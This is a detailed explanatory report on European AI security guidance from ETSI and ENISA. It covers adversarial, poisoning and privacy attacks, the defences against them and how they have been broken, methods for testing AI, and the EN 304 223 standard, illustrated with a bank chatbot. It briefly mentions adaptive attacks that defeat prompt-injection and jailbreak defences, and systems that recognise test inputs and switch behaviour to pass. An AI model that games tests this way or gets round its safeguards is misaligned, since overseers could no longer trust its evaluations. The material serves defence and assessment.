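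Differential privacy has the strongest theoretical basis of the defences for private records. ETSI warned, as ENISA did, that it can greatly reduce accuracy, particularly in large models trained on complex data. MemGuard, which reduces accuracy less, adds noise to the model's confidence scores. Attackers often use their own classifier to decide whether a record was in the training data, and MemGuard chooses the noise to fool that classifier, in effect carrying out an evasion attack on it.

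### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2016, looked like a very strong defence against evasion until someone designed an attack for it. Developers train one network, the teacher, and then train a second on the teacher's probabilities instead of the original labels. If the teacher gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a dog and 10% of showing a cat, the second network is trained on both numbers.

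A network calculates a raw score for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues divided the scores by a number called the temperature before this conversion. They used a high temperature during training and set it back to 1 afterwards.

Suppose a network chooses between two answers whose scores differ by d. It gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If T = 20 during training, the network has to learn a difference of about 59 to give that answer a probability of 95%. When T is set back to 1, the same difference gives the other answer a probability of less than 10⁻²⁵.

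Many attacks measure how small changes to a picture affect the probabilities. In a distilled network, the probabilities barely move, so the attacker can't tell which changes help.

In the original experiment, Papernot and colleagues tried to fool networks trained with and without distillation. For handwritten digits, distillation cut the attack's success rate from about 96% to 0.5%. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, it cut the rate from about 88% to 5%. The networks lost very little accuracy on ordinary pictures.

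In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got around the defence with three new attacks that used the raw scores. These scores still respond to small changes in the input, so they could guide the search for adversarial examples. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation. The defence had only made the adversarial examples harder to find with older methods.

ETSI reported in March 2021 that distillation was "less effective against adaptive attackers", citing Carlini and Wagner. This understated the problem, since the defence had failed every time. ETSI's description was still more useful than ENISA's list, which gave defensive distillation as an example of resilient design in December 2021, about four years after Carlini and Wagner published their attacks. ENISA chose it again in 2023 for its hypothetical osteoporosis clinic.

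ENISA warned about adaptive attackers in general terms but did not rank its example defences, so a developer could reasonably have picked distillation over adversarial training, which takes much more computing time. ENISA could have avoided this by checking its examples against ETSI's survey, which had been public for months.

ETSI described a wider group of defences, called gradient masking, that have the same weakness. Some add steps that make it impossible to calculate directly how a small change to the input affects the model's output, but attackers can replace those steps with a smooth approximation. Others add randomness so that the effect differs each time, but attackers can average over many attempts.

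### How strong the defences are now

Adversarial training has lasted much better than distillation, but it is far from a complete solution. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary, undefended model classifies almost none correctly under these attacks.

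| Test | Models | Mean accuracy, ordinary pictures | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value changes by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, whole change has length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value changes by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each value changes by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

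CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The last column compares each model's accuracy on ordinary pictures with that of an undefended model of the same or a similar design.

The best model in the first test has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so an attacker can fool it on about a quarter of pictures with changes that most people would hardly notice. The model gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

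These figures need some caution. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the comparison doesn't cover the newest work. Bunzel could find an undefended model with exactly the same design for only about half of the 186 models, and used a similar one for nearly all the rest. Among the exact matches, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points across the four tests. Bunzel's chart captions also give 64% as the highest robust accuracy in the first test, which contradicts the text.

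These models may also be less robust than their leaderboard scores suggest. AutoAttack is the same for every model, and an attacker who studies one particular model might do better. The usual test also covers only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026), which introduces a testing tool, attacked ten models from the first test, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, using three kinds of change to look for failures that a single test would miss.

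The evidence for backdoor defences is weaker. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers that proposed such defences between 2018 and 2025 and found that researchers had almost never tested them against adaptive attackers. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, but only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Most tests used simple, visible triggers, and few papers reported how much time or memory a defence needed.

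Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. When they used harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than the original papers had claimed. This is a good reason to doubt the early results for STRIP, the second most common point of comparison in the papers they reviewed.

Abad and colleagues also found that nearly 60% of the defences act only after training, when the backdoor is already in the model. Fewer than 5% concentrate on the data before training. They considered this a mistake because there are better chances to stop an attack at earlier stages. In the airport example, checking the labels would probably be more effective than looking for a metal star in every bag.

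Defences for language models have had similar problems. In 2025, researchers designed adaptive attacks on published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The attacks got past most of the defences tested, including some whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

### Is a breakable defence worth having?

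ETSI accepted that attackers could easily break most defences against evasion by adapting to them. It argued that these defences can still be good enough for some uses, because an adaptive attack takes more effort and is therefore less likely in practice.

This argument makes sense for the osteoporosis clinic. An attacker would have to break into the scanner to alter an X-ray and would gain little from one wrong diagnosis, so even a modest obstacle might be enough. The argument is much weaker for a spam filter, because a spammer who spends a month designing an adaptive attack can use it on millions of messages.

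The extra effort may also be needed only once. After Carlini and Wagner published their attacks and code, other people could break distilled networks without having to work out how. ETSI also argued, in its own work on threats, that attackers who use AI are more likely to succeed in mounting an attack. If AI can do most of the work of adapting an attack, defences that force attackers to adapt offer less protection.

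Whether a weak defence is worth using therefore depends partly on its drawbacks. Rounding confidence scores has almost none, so a company loses little if it doesn't help. Adversarial training can lower accuracy by eight points and require many times the computing power, so a company should first have good evidence that it stops the attacks the company expects.

### The 2024 version

ETSI reissued the survey in July 2024 as a Technical Report, TR 104 222. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) covers the same five attacks and the same defences as the original, and repeats the mistake about models that nobody can update. It also cites the same 96 references, none newer than 2021, so a developer who relied on it would miss three years of research, including nearly all the work on attacks against chatbots.

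ETSI added a sentence describing the defences as ways to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control for attacks". The AI Act, whose final text dates from June 2024, uses almost identical wording. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the Act's technical solutions for high-risk systems, which include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples. ETSI probably took the phrase from the Act, although that passage does not mention it.

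A year later, ETSI (2025) wrote that Article 15 "may be met by" its reports and specifications, including this survey. It also warned that following one of these documents doesn't give complete assurance of meeting the intent of the law. That warning is worth taking seriously because the survey contains no requirements, and ETSI reported in 2021 that attackers had already broken some of the defences in it.

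## How do the European documents say AI should be tested?

A tester who checks a payroll program can work out from the tax rules what each payslip should show, run the program and compare the two. Nobody has such rules for finding knives in X-ray images. If someone could write them down, the airport could have programmed them and would not have needed machine learning. A person has to look at each test picture instead, and nobody can look at every picture the model might receive. Engineers call this the test oracle problem, because in testing an oracle is whatever decides if an output is right. (ENISA used the same word for attacks that probe a model with queries.)

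ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes two further difficulties. Training data shapes a model's behaviour, so testers should examine the data as well as the model. A model that keeps learning after deployment can also give different answers to the same input at different times, so test results may go out of date.

The report covers three tasks: making test inputs, deciding whether the model failed on them, and judging whether the testing was sufficient. It deals only with the machine learning component and leaves out tests of how that component works with the rest of a system. ETSI published the report in July 2024 and lists no earlier version, but the research is older. None of the dated works the report cites is newer than 2021.

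### Methods from ordinary software

A fuzzer feeds an ordinary program thousands of randomly altered inputs and keeps the ones that make it run new parts of its code. Odena and Goodfellow adapted this to neural networks in 2018. For images, their tool adds random noise to a picture, up to a limit the tester sets, and keeps the new picture if the network responds in a sufficiently new way. ETSI lists this method under mutation testing, a term software engineers normally use for planting faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

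Metamorphic testing, which ETSI also lists under mutation, checks outputs against known relations between them. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 still knows that it equals the sine of 1.3 + 2π. Similarly, the airport's model should give the same answer for a picture of a bag and its mirror image. If it finds a knife in only one, it has made a mistake. The tester can detect this without labelling either picture, but the test does not catch a model that misses the knife in both.

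Differential testing compares the model with another system that does the same job. If the two disagree about whether a bag contains a knife, at least one is wrong. Pei and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, which searches for inputs that make the systems disagree. ETSI warned that the second system may have errors of its own. This is a particular problem for security tests, because an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others, and the test can't detect a mistake that both systems make.

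### Attacking the model

The largest part of the report describes 20 techniques for making adversarial examples. Twelve require full knowledge of the model, and eight work without it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs full knowledge, is one of the simplest.

Suppose a tiny model calculates a score of 2a − 3b + c from three brightness values and labels a picture "knife" if the score is above zero and "safe" otherwise. A picture with values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.5, so the model labels it "knife". FGSM changes every value by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the model's error. With a step of 0.1, it lowers a, raises b and lowers c. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6 to −0.1, and the label changes to "safe".

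If a tester instead moved each value up or down by 0.1 at random, the chance of fooling the model would be one in eight. Real pictures have thousands of values, and random changes to them mostly cancel out. A fuzzer that adds random noise can therefore repeatedly fail to fool a model that FGSM fools in one step.

ETSI rated the techniques by how much computing they take, how many queries they need, and their "quality", meaning how close the altered input stays to the original. The table shows some of the techniques.

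| Technique | Knowledge of the model | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Full | High | High | Low |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | Full | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini/Wagner | Full | Low | Low | Very high |
| Fast adaptive boundary | Full | High | Medium | Very high |
| Boundary | None | Low | Low | Medium |
| Square | None | Medium | Low | Medium |
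| Rotation and translation | None | High | Low | High |

The ratings help a tester with a limited budget, but at least one is doubtful. ETSI rated the Square attack's query efficiency as low in its table and high in its text. The text is more likely to be right, since the attack's inventors presented it as query-efficient.

A tester can also get a misleading pass by using a good attack badly. ETSI noted that PGD needs careful tuning, especially of its step size, and described a newer version that adjusts the step size automatically. The Carlini/Wagner attack can instead give a misleading failure, because it has no limit on how much it may change a picture and so, according to ETSI, always succeeds. The useful result is the size of the change, and the tester has to decide beforehand how large a change counts as a failure.

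ETSI described the main components of AutoAttack, the set of attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, but did not advise testers to run them together or recommend any other minimum set. It suggested that transferability justifies building a database of adversarial examples. A database reduces the work of testing, but a developer could train a model on its contents so that the model passes without being much harder to attack. ETSI told testers to rule out a related danger, that a system might recognise the test examples and switch to special behaviour, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did to cheat emissions tests.

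All 20 techniques address evasion attacks. The report gives no method for finding a backdoor, detecting poisoned training data, or measuring how much a model reveals about its training data, although ETSI began by listing confidentiality as one of the properties at stake.

### Deciding whether a test has failed

In an adversarial attack test, it is fairly easy to decide whether the model has failed if the original picture has a trusted label. The tester assumes that a small change to the picture should not alter the right answer, so a different answer from the model is a failure. That assumption no longer holds if the attack changes the picture so much that a person would also give a different answer.

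When no label is available, ETSI suggested using metamorphic relations or reference systems as oracles, and both can also supply test inputs. It also suggested checking for "not a number", an error value that some programming languages return when a calculation goes wrong. This check reveals faults in the arithmetic, but a model can still misclassify a knife as an umbrella when its arithmetic is correct.

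A statistical oracle checks many answers at once. For example, if staff at a training centre put knives in 2% of 10,000 test bags, the model should flag about 200. If it flags only 50, something is wrong, though the tester can't tell which bags it missed. Even if it flags 200, it might have missed 100 knives and raised 100 false alarms. ETSI described such an oracle as giving a probability instead of a definite verdict.

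### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of the code. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons (the small units that make up the network) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold during testing.

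An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons. Each neuron computes one sum and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Neuron | Sum | Output for test A (0.9, 0.3) | Output for test B (0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | x₂ − x₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of zero, test A activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Test B activates the other two, bringing total coverage to 100%. If the tester raises the threshold to 0.3, only neurons 1 and 2 count, and coverage falls to 50%.

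The formula that ETSI printed instead counts a neuron only if every test input activates it, so coverage in this example would be 0%, and adding tests could never raise it. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the measure is supposed to count neurons that at least one test activates, and ETSI's formulas for similar measures work that way.

Now suppose the network answers "knife" if the outputs of neurons 1 and 3 add up to more than 0.5, and "safe" otherwise. Test A gives 0.8, so the answer is "knife", and test B gives 0, so the answer is "safe". If both answers are right, the network has passed every test with full coverage. But an attacker could take a bag with inputs of 0.8 and 0.4, which gives 0.6 and is labelled "knife", and lower the first input to 0.7. The total then falls to 0.4, and the network answers "safe". The altered bag activates the same neurons as test A, so a tester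 who kept only inputs that raised coverage would discard it, even though it exposes the weakness.

Finer measures reduce this problem. One divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If every neuron ranged from 0 to 1 and k is 4, tests A and B reach 6 of the 16 sections, or 37.5%. Another counts outputs above or below the training range. These neurons can't output less than zero, so if each one output zero at some point in training, no test can score more than 50%.

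ETSI also described "surprise adequacy", which measures how far the network's response to a test input is from its responses to the training data. Unfamiliar inputs at least score higher on this measure, but an unfamiliar picture can be harmless, such as an X-ray of a bag full of seashells.

The case for neuron coverage rests largely on early results. Pei and colleagues found thousands of inputs that caused mistakes in models for images, driving and malware, and improved some of the models by retraining them on those inputs. But their tool searched for inputs that made models disagree as well as increasing coverage, so its success does not show that coverage was responsible.

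Later studies were less favourable to coverage. Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks in 2019 and found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that trying to increase neuron coverage could produce test sets that revealed fewer defects. ETSI cited Dong and colleagues and advised testers not to rely on coverage alone. High coverage is poor evidence of security, though testers may still be able to tell from low coverage that their test pictures are too similar.

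### When to stop testing

For deciding when to stop, ETSI preferred direct measures of robustness. One is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f(x) and f(x′) are the outputs, and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest λ for which this is always true. In the small network above, the total never changes by more than twice the largest change to either input, so λ is 2. The bag with a total of 0.6 is 0.1 above the cut-off, so an attack that changes each input by less than 0.05 cannot alter the answer.

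ETSI wrote that a network with a smaller constant could be considered more robust. But a model that answers "safe" for every bag has a constant of zero, so testers have to measure accuracy as well. The constant can also be impossible to calculate for a large network.

The CLEVER score instead uses a sample of points to estimate the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's answer. It is more practical, but the estimate can be wrong. Goodfellow showed in 2018 that gradient masking, the weakness behind several broken defences, can make the score too high.

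ETSI left the target to the tester, who should set a robustness goal before starting, and did not suggest a figure.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks covers some of the same topics. Portail Qualité lists an overview from 2021 and a second part from 2023 on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. CEN and CENELEC adopted the overview in 2023, but the list records no European adoption of the second part. Neither TR 104 066 nor EN 304 223 cites the series, so ETSI's guidance does not depend on it. The adopted part is a technical report and contains no requirements for an assessor to enforce.

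### Assessing conformance with EN 304 223

EN 304 223 requires developers to test what they release and system operators to test before deployment. The standard does not specify which attacks to try, set a numerical threshold for robustness, or refer to TR 104 066. If the airport's model withstands an attack on 60% of test pictures, the standard gives no basis for deciding whether that is enough.

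In the introduction to the standard, ETSI described a separate document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the British trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development on 15 January, more than a month after ETSI had adopted the standard.

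Companies that wanted to claim conformance at that point had a list of requirements but no agreed rules on what evidence to show or what counted as a pass. An assessor could ask for test reports and check that the tests had taken place, but would have to rely on their own expertise to judge whether the tests were any good. One assessor might therefore accept a quick FGSM test that another would reject.

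ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) includes criteria for security from vulnerabilities and for explainability, among other qualities. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says it also covers robustness, bias and ways to build testing into the whole machine learning lifecycle.

ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008 on 27 January, arguing that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out an automated, continuing assessment of quality, safety, security, transparency and governance. Repeated assessment keeps results up to date, but it does not make a weak test stronger, so a system that runs the same FGSM test every night will keep missing the same attacks.

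### Attacks that nobody tried

ETSI defined a pass only as a test in which "no vulnerability has been detected". How well a pass predicts resistance to other attacks depends on how they differ from the ones tested.

Random testing supports a fairly strong claim about ordinary mistakes. If the airport tests 3,000 randomly chosen bags and the model gets them all right, the airport can be 95% confident that the error rate for similar bags is below about 0.1%. But a smuggler doesn't pack bags at random, and needs to find only one arrangement that fools the model, even if only one in a million does.

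Passing a test against a strong attack is reasonable evidence that a model will withstand weaker attacks of the same kind. If a well-tuned PGD search with many steps can't find a harmful change, FGSM, which takes a single step, is unlikely to find one within the same limit. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model will withstand other kinds of change. Rotating a picture by a few degrees, for example, can alter thousands of pixels by far more than the usual limit, although a person would hardly notice.

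Passing is weakest as evidence about an attack that someone designs later for the particular defence, as the Carlini/Wagner attack on defensive distillation showed.

Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of, and only within its limits. The proof for the small network shows that every change below 0.05 to that one bag is harmless, however it is made. It does not cover a change of 0.06 or a different bag.

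A defensible claim that a model "passed adversarial testing" would therefore name the attacks, their settings, the largest change they could make, what the attacker knew and which version of the model the tester used. Without those details, a buyer can't tell how thoroughly the tester attacked the model. TR 104 066 provides most of the terms needed for such a claim but no template for reporting it.

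## What does the European Standard EN 304 223 require, and of whom?

EN 304 223 consists of 72 provisions for the people and companies who build AI systems, run them or control their data. ETSI worded 49 of them as requirements, with "shall", and the other 23 as recommendations, with "should". Most of the provisions concern which risks an organisation assesses, what it records, when it tests and whom it informs, and none names a technique for making a model harder to fool.

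### A British text becomes a European Standard

In November 2023, the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, led the writing of guidelines for secure AI development. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built on them in its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary set of numbered provisions published on 31 January 2025. The guidelines covered design, development, deployment and operation, and the code added a phase for the end of a system's life.

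DSIT had consulted on the plan between May and August 2024. It reported that 80% of respondents endorsed it and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. According to UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes code of practice for cyber security of AI*, respondents were judging 12 principles. The final code has 13, so these figures don't quite apply to it.

The British government intended from the start to take the code to ETSI. DSIT (2025) announced that ETSI's Securing AI committee would use it to develop a global standard. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) said that TS 104 223 would be based on the code and TR 104 128 on an accompanying guide. ETSI is not an EU body, so Britain could still work through it after leaving the EU in 2020, and the NCSC had helped to found its AI security group.

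The committee completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after the code appeared, and barely changed the code's provisions. The approval procedure for the European Standard ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI announced the result on 15 January 2026. In the announcement, carried by SecurityWorldMarket as *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, ETSI described the standard as the first globally applicable European Standard for AI cybersecurity.

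Most of the changes were to the text around the provisions. ETSI (2025) changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and removed the instruction to consult British data protection guidance. It added ongoing maintenance to the definition of system operators and explained how two of the code's groups relate to roles in the AI Act. It also dropped a table of examples in which DSIT had said that companies that sell models without developing or deploying them were probably out of scope. The standard doesn't settle whether these companies have any duties.

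When ETSI turned the specification TS 104 223 into the standard EN 304 223, its most useful correction was to make 21 outside documents optional reading. The specification had listed them as "necessary for the application" of the text. They included Cisco's framework for responsible AI and a test version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a literal reader might have thought that compliance meant applying other companies' internal policies.

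Some traces of the British original remain, such as the definition of end-users, which still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI also introduced two faulty cross-references. One points to the clause on infrastructure for provisions on open source, and the other points to the clause on supply chains for details on securing data, but neither clause contains that material.

The British origin is more obvious in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), which gives examples of how to meet each provision. It relies heavily on guidance from the NCSC and Britain's data protection regulator. In its example of a company that detects fraud, it recommends consulting the standards of the FCA, the British financial regulator, so a company in Madrid would have to find the local equivalents itself.

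### Five phases and thirteen principles

ETSI arranged the provisions under 13 principles in five phases.

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
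| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
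| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Of the 49 requirements, 40 apply to design and development and only three to maintenance, although attackers can target a system for as long as it is in use. These counts are only a rough guide, because some requirements demand far more than others. One requires developers to resist attacks in general, while another requires them to include the right colleague in planning discussions.

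The standard covers all kinds of AI systems, including generative AI, but ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them.

### Five groups of people

Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, maintain it, or do either for a client. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One company can belong to all three groups.

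End-users are employees and consumers who use the system. The standard exists partly to protect them, but it also gives them one duty, to protect sensitive data such as training data. This duty makes sense for an employee with access to the data, but a customer who asks a chatbot about overdraft fees has no training data to protect.

Affected entities are harder to identify. The definition, which ETSI copied from the British code, covers people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, the definition excludes someone whose loan application an AI system rejects. ETSI probably meant people who are affected by a system without using it.

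ETSI matched only developers and system operators to roles in the AI Act. It wrote that developers "can be" providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service. System operators can be deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system in their work, and can also be providers if they change the system.

ETSI was right to hedge, because the roles in the standard and the Act don't match exactly. Someone who adapts a model is already a developer under the standard, but becomes a provider under the Act only when the system goes on the market or into service. Data custodians have no counterpart in the Act, and the Act's importers and distributors have none in the standard. The Act also uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers and several others, which readers can easily confuse with the standard's use of the word.

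*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how Article 25 can move a party into a different role, so that whoever controls a system is accountable for it. A deployer of a high-risk system becomes its provider by substantially modifying it or putting its own name on it. A deployer of any other system becomes the provider of a high-risk one by changing the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. ETSI's phrase about operators who "make changes" is looser than Article 25, under which rewriting a chatbot's greeting would not be enough to make a deployer a provider.

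### The provisions that deal with attacks

These are the provisions that matter most for the attacks that ENISA and ETSI had described.

| Provision | Who | Force | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers, operators | Shall | Design and build systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures |
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers, operators | Shall | Analyse threats and manage risks |
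| 5.1.3-1 | Developers, operators | Should | Cover poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in threat modelling |
| 5.2.2-2 | Developers | Shall | Limit attacks through any programming interface they offer to outsiders |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers, operators | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Shall | Publish hashes for model components they share |
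| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Shall | Record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Should | Include the exact source, with the date and time |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | Should | Check whether outputs reveal private details of the model or its training data |
| 5.4.2-1 | Operators | Shall | Log what the system and its users do |
| 5.4.2-2 | Operators | Should | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |

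**Withstanding attacks.** Provision 5.1.2-2, the most ambitious, requires AI systems to "withstand" attacks. ETSI can't have meant that every attack must fail, because it warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a company applies. Nobody could fully meet such a requirement. Even the best defended image classifier in Bunzel's main comparison gave wrong answers on about a quarter of pictures under attack.

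In the guide, ETSI interpreted "withstand" more practically. A developer lists the threats to the design, chooses a standard control for each, documents the control and links it to a test. The developer also plans how to monitor the system and recover from failures. On this reading, "withstand" describes a process, and an attack could still succeed against a company that followed it carefully.

The provision may also cover fewer attacks than it seems to. ETSI defined an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes using specially crafted inputs, and classed poisoning as one type. Someone who copies a model by querying it wants correct answers, so model extraction arguably falls outside the definition, as does membership inference. The guide's example for this provision includes extraction and privacy attacks, but the guide can't add requirements to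 the standard.

Developers and operators have to model threats, and do so again whenever they introduce or change a setting. For example, if a bank raises the score at which its model flags a payment as fraud, it has to consider whether fraudsters could now get more payments past it. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, considering membership inference attacks. ETSI dropped the British code's definition of an inference attack.

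A developer who sells access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it queries, has to apply controls against attacks. ETSI mentioned a limit on the rate of queries as an example. Suppose a rival needs 100,000 answers to copy a lender's scoring model. At 60 queries a minute, the rival would have them in about 28 hours. At 1,000 a day, it would take 100 days, giving the lender much longer to notice. The standard gives no figure, understandably, since a suitable limit depends on how honest customers use the service. The guide also leaves the number open, and its example is a limit of "X requests per minute per user".

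**Hashes.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If someone alters even one of a model's parameters, the hash changes completely. A bank that downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. If they match, nobody has tampered with the file on the way. An intruder might replace both the file and the hash on a download site, so it helps to publish the hash in several places, as ETSI suggested for small developers. A matching hash doesn't rule out earlier problems, such as a backdoor introduced during training.

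**Public data.** ETSI recommended that developers record the date when they download public data, acknowledging that people are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. If an attacker takes over a website on 3 March and fills it with poisoned text, a developer who copied the site in February is safe, while one who copied it in April may have a poisoned model. Developers who recorded only the address can't tell which group they are in. It is hard to see why ETSI didn't make recording the date a requirement, because a program that collects web pages can do it automatically.

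The wording of provision 5.2.3-3 suggests that a company has to test a model itself before using it, whatever the model's developer has reported. Under ETSI's guide, however, a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model may consult external evaluations instead of running independent tests. A careful company should follow the standard, which is stricter. Someone else's evaluation probably used a different version of the model or a different task, and reading its results doesn't check them as re-running the test would.

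**Monitoring.** Operators have to keep logs but do not have to analyse them. An operator could therefore log evidence of an extraction attack for a year, never look at it and still comply. In the guide's example of what analysis can achieve, the number of payments flagged by a fraud detection model jumps by 20%. The team examines the recent training data, finds skewed entries and goes back to an earlier version of the model.

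### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about cards, fees and mortgages. It chooses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, retrains it on old customer chats and runs it on its own servers. ETSI's guide has no scenario quite like this. The closest are a company whose chatbot uses an outside provider's model through an API, and a law firm that combines an open model with confidential casework.

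The laboratory that released the model is a developer, and so is the bank, because it adapts the model. The bank is also the system operator and the data custodian for the old chats, and its customers are end-users. Under the AI Act, the bank would probably be both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, because it builds the chatbot, puts it into service under its own name and uses it.

If the laboratory claims to follow the standard, it has to test the model before release, publish hashes, document its public training data and provide security updates where possible. It also has to report any threats it can't resolve. But it may never have made that claim. ETSI also wrote that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, but didn't list which ones. The bank has to carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but the standard only recommends that the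 bank ensure the provider follows it.

Before building anything, the bank has to write down what problem the chatbot would solve, what the security risks are and how the bank would reduce them. It then has to assess the model as an external component and re-run evaluations on it. If the model can also process images and the chatbot needs only text, the bank has to manage the extra risk, for example by blocking images.

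If the laboratory has not revealed where its training data came from, or has documented the model poorly in other ways, the bank has to justify its choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. It also has to share this documentation with end-users in an accessible form. Attackers might read it too, so the bank would have to describe the model's weaknesses with care.

The retraining creates a new danger, because the old chats contain names and account numbers that the model may memorise. A fraudster could then try to get the chatbot to repeat them. The bank has to check and clean the chats before training and keep them in a separate environment with restricted access. As data custodian, it also has to make sure that a public chatbot is an appropriate use for a model trained on such sensitive data. The standard recommends, but does not require, testing whether the finished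 chatbot reveals training data. Thorough cleaning is the better protection, since a model can't repeat an account number it has never seen, but the bank would need the test to find anything the cleaning had missed.

The bank has to test the whole system before customers use it. Under the standard, the operator is meant to do this with the developer's support, so that each can notice what the other has missed. This bank is both operator and developer, so the recommendation to use independent testers matters more for it than for a bank that buys a finished chatbot.

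If the chatbot can look up balances or block cards, the bank must give it only the permissions it needs for those tasks. This provision matters even more for AI agents. The bank must also tell customers how it uses their conversations, what the chatbot does badly, which threats remain and when it plans to update the model. It must publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and maintain and test plans for incidents and recovery. When it retires the chatbot, it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

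The bank could instead hire a software company to adapt the model and run the chatbot. That company would be the developer and a system operator. The bank would still be the data custodian for its chats and would depend on its contract to find out what the company had tested.

### How the standard differs from the 2021 reports

ENISA's 2021 list of controls and ETSI's survey of defences from the same year named dozens of techniques, but EN 304 223 does not mention adversarial training, randomised smoothing, STRIP or differential privacy. For poisoning, ENISA named several techniques, while the standard's only instruction is to apply "checks and sanitisation" to the data.

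ENISA's report at least pointed the airport with the dishonest labeller to methods for rejecting harmful training examples. The standard requires the airport to carry out due diligence on the labelling company and check the data it receives, but the airport has to work out for itself which check would find 1,000 wrong labels among 100,000.

The standard shows more clearly than ENISA's list of controls who should act. ENISA tied its controls to stages of the lifecycle, but ETSI named the people responsible in most provisions, so the airport and its supplier can divide the work. The standard also separates requirements from recommendations, which ENISA's list did not do.

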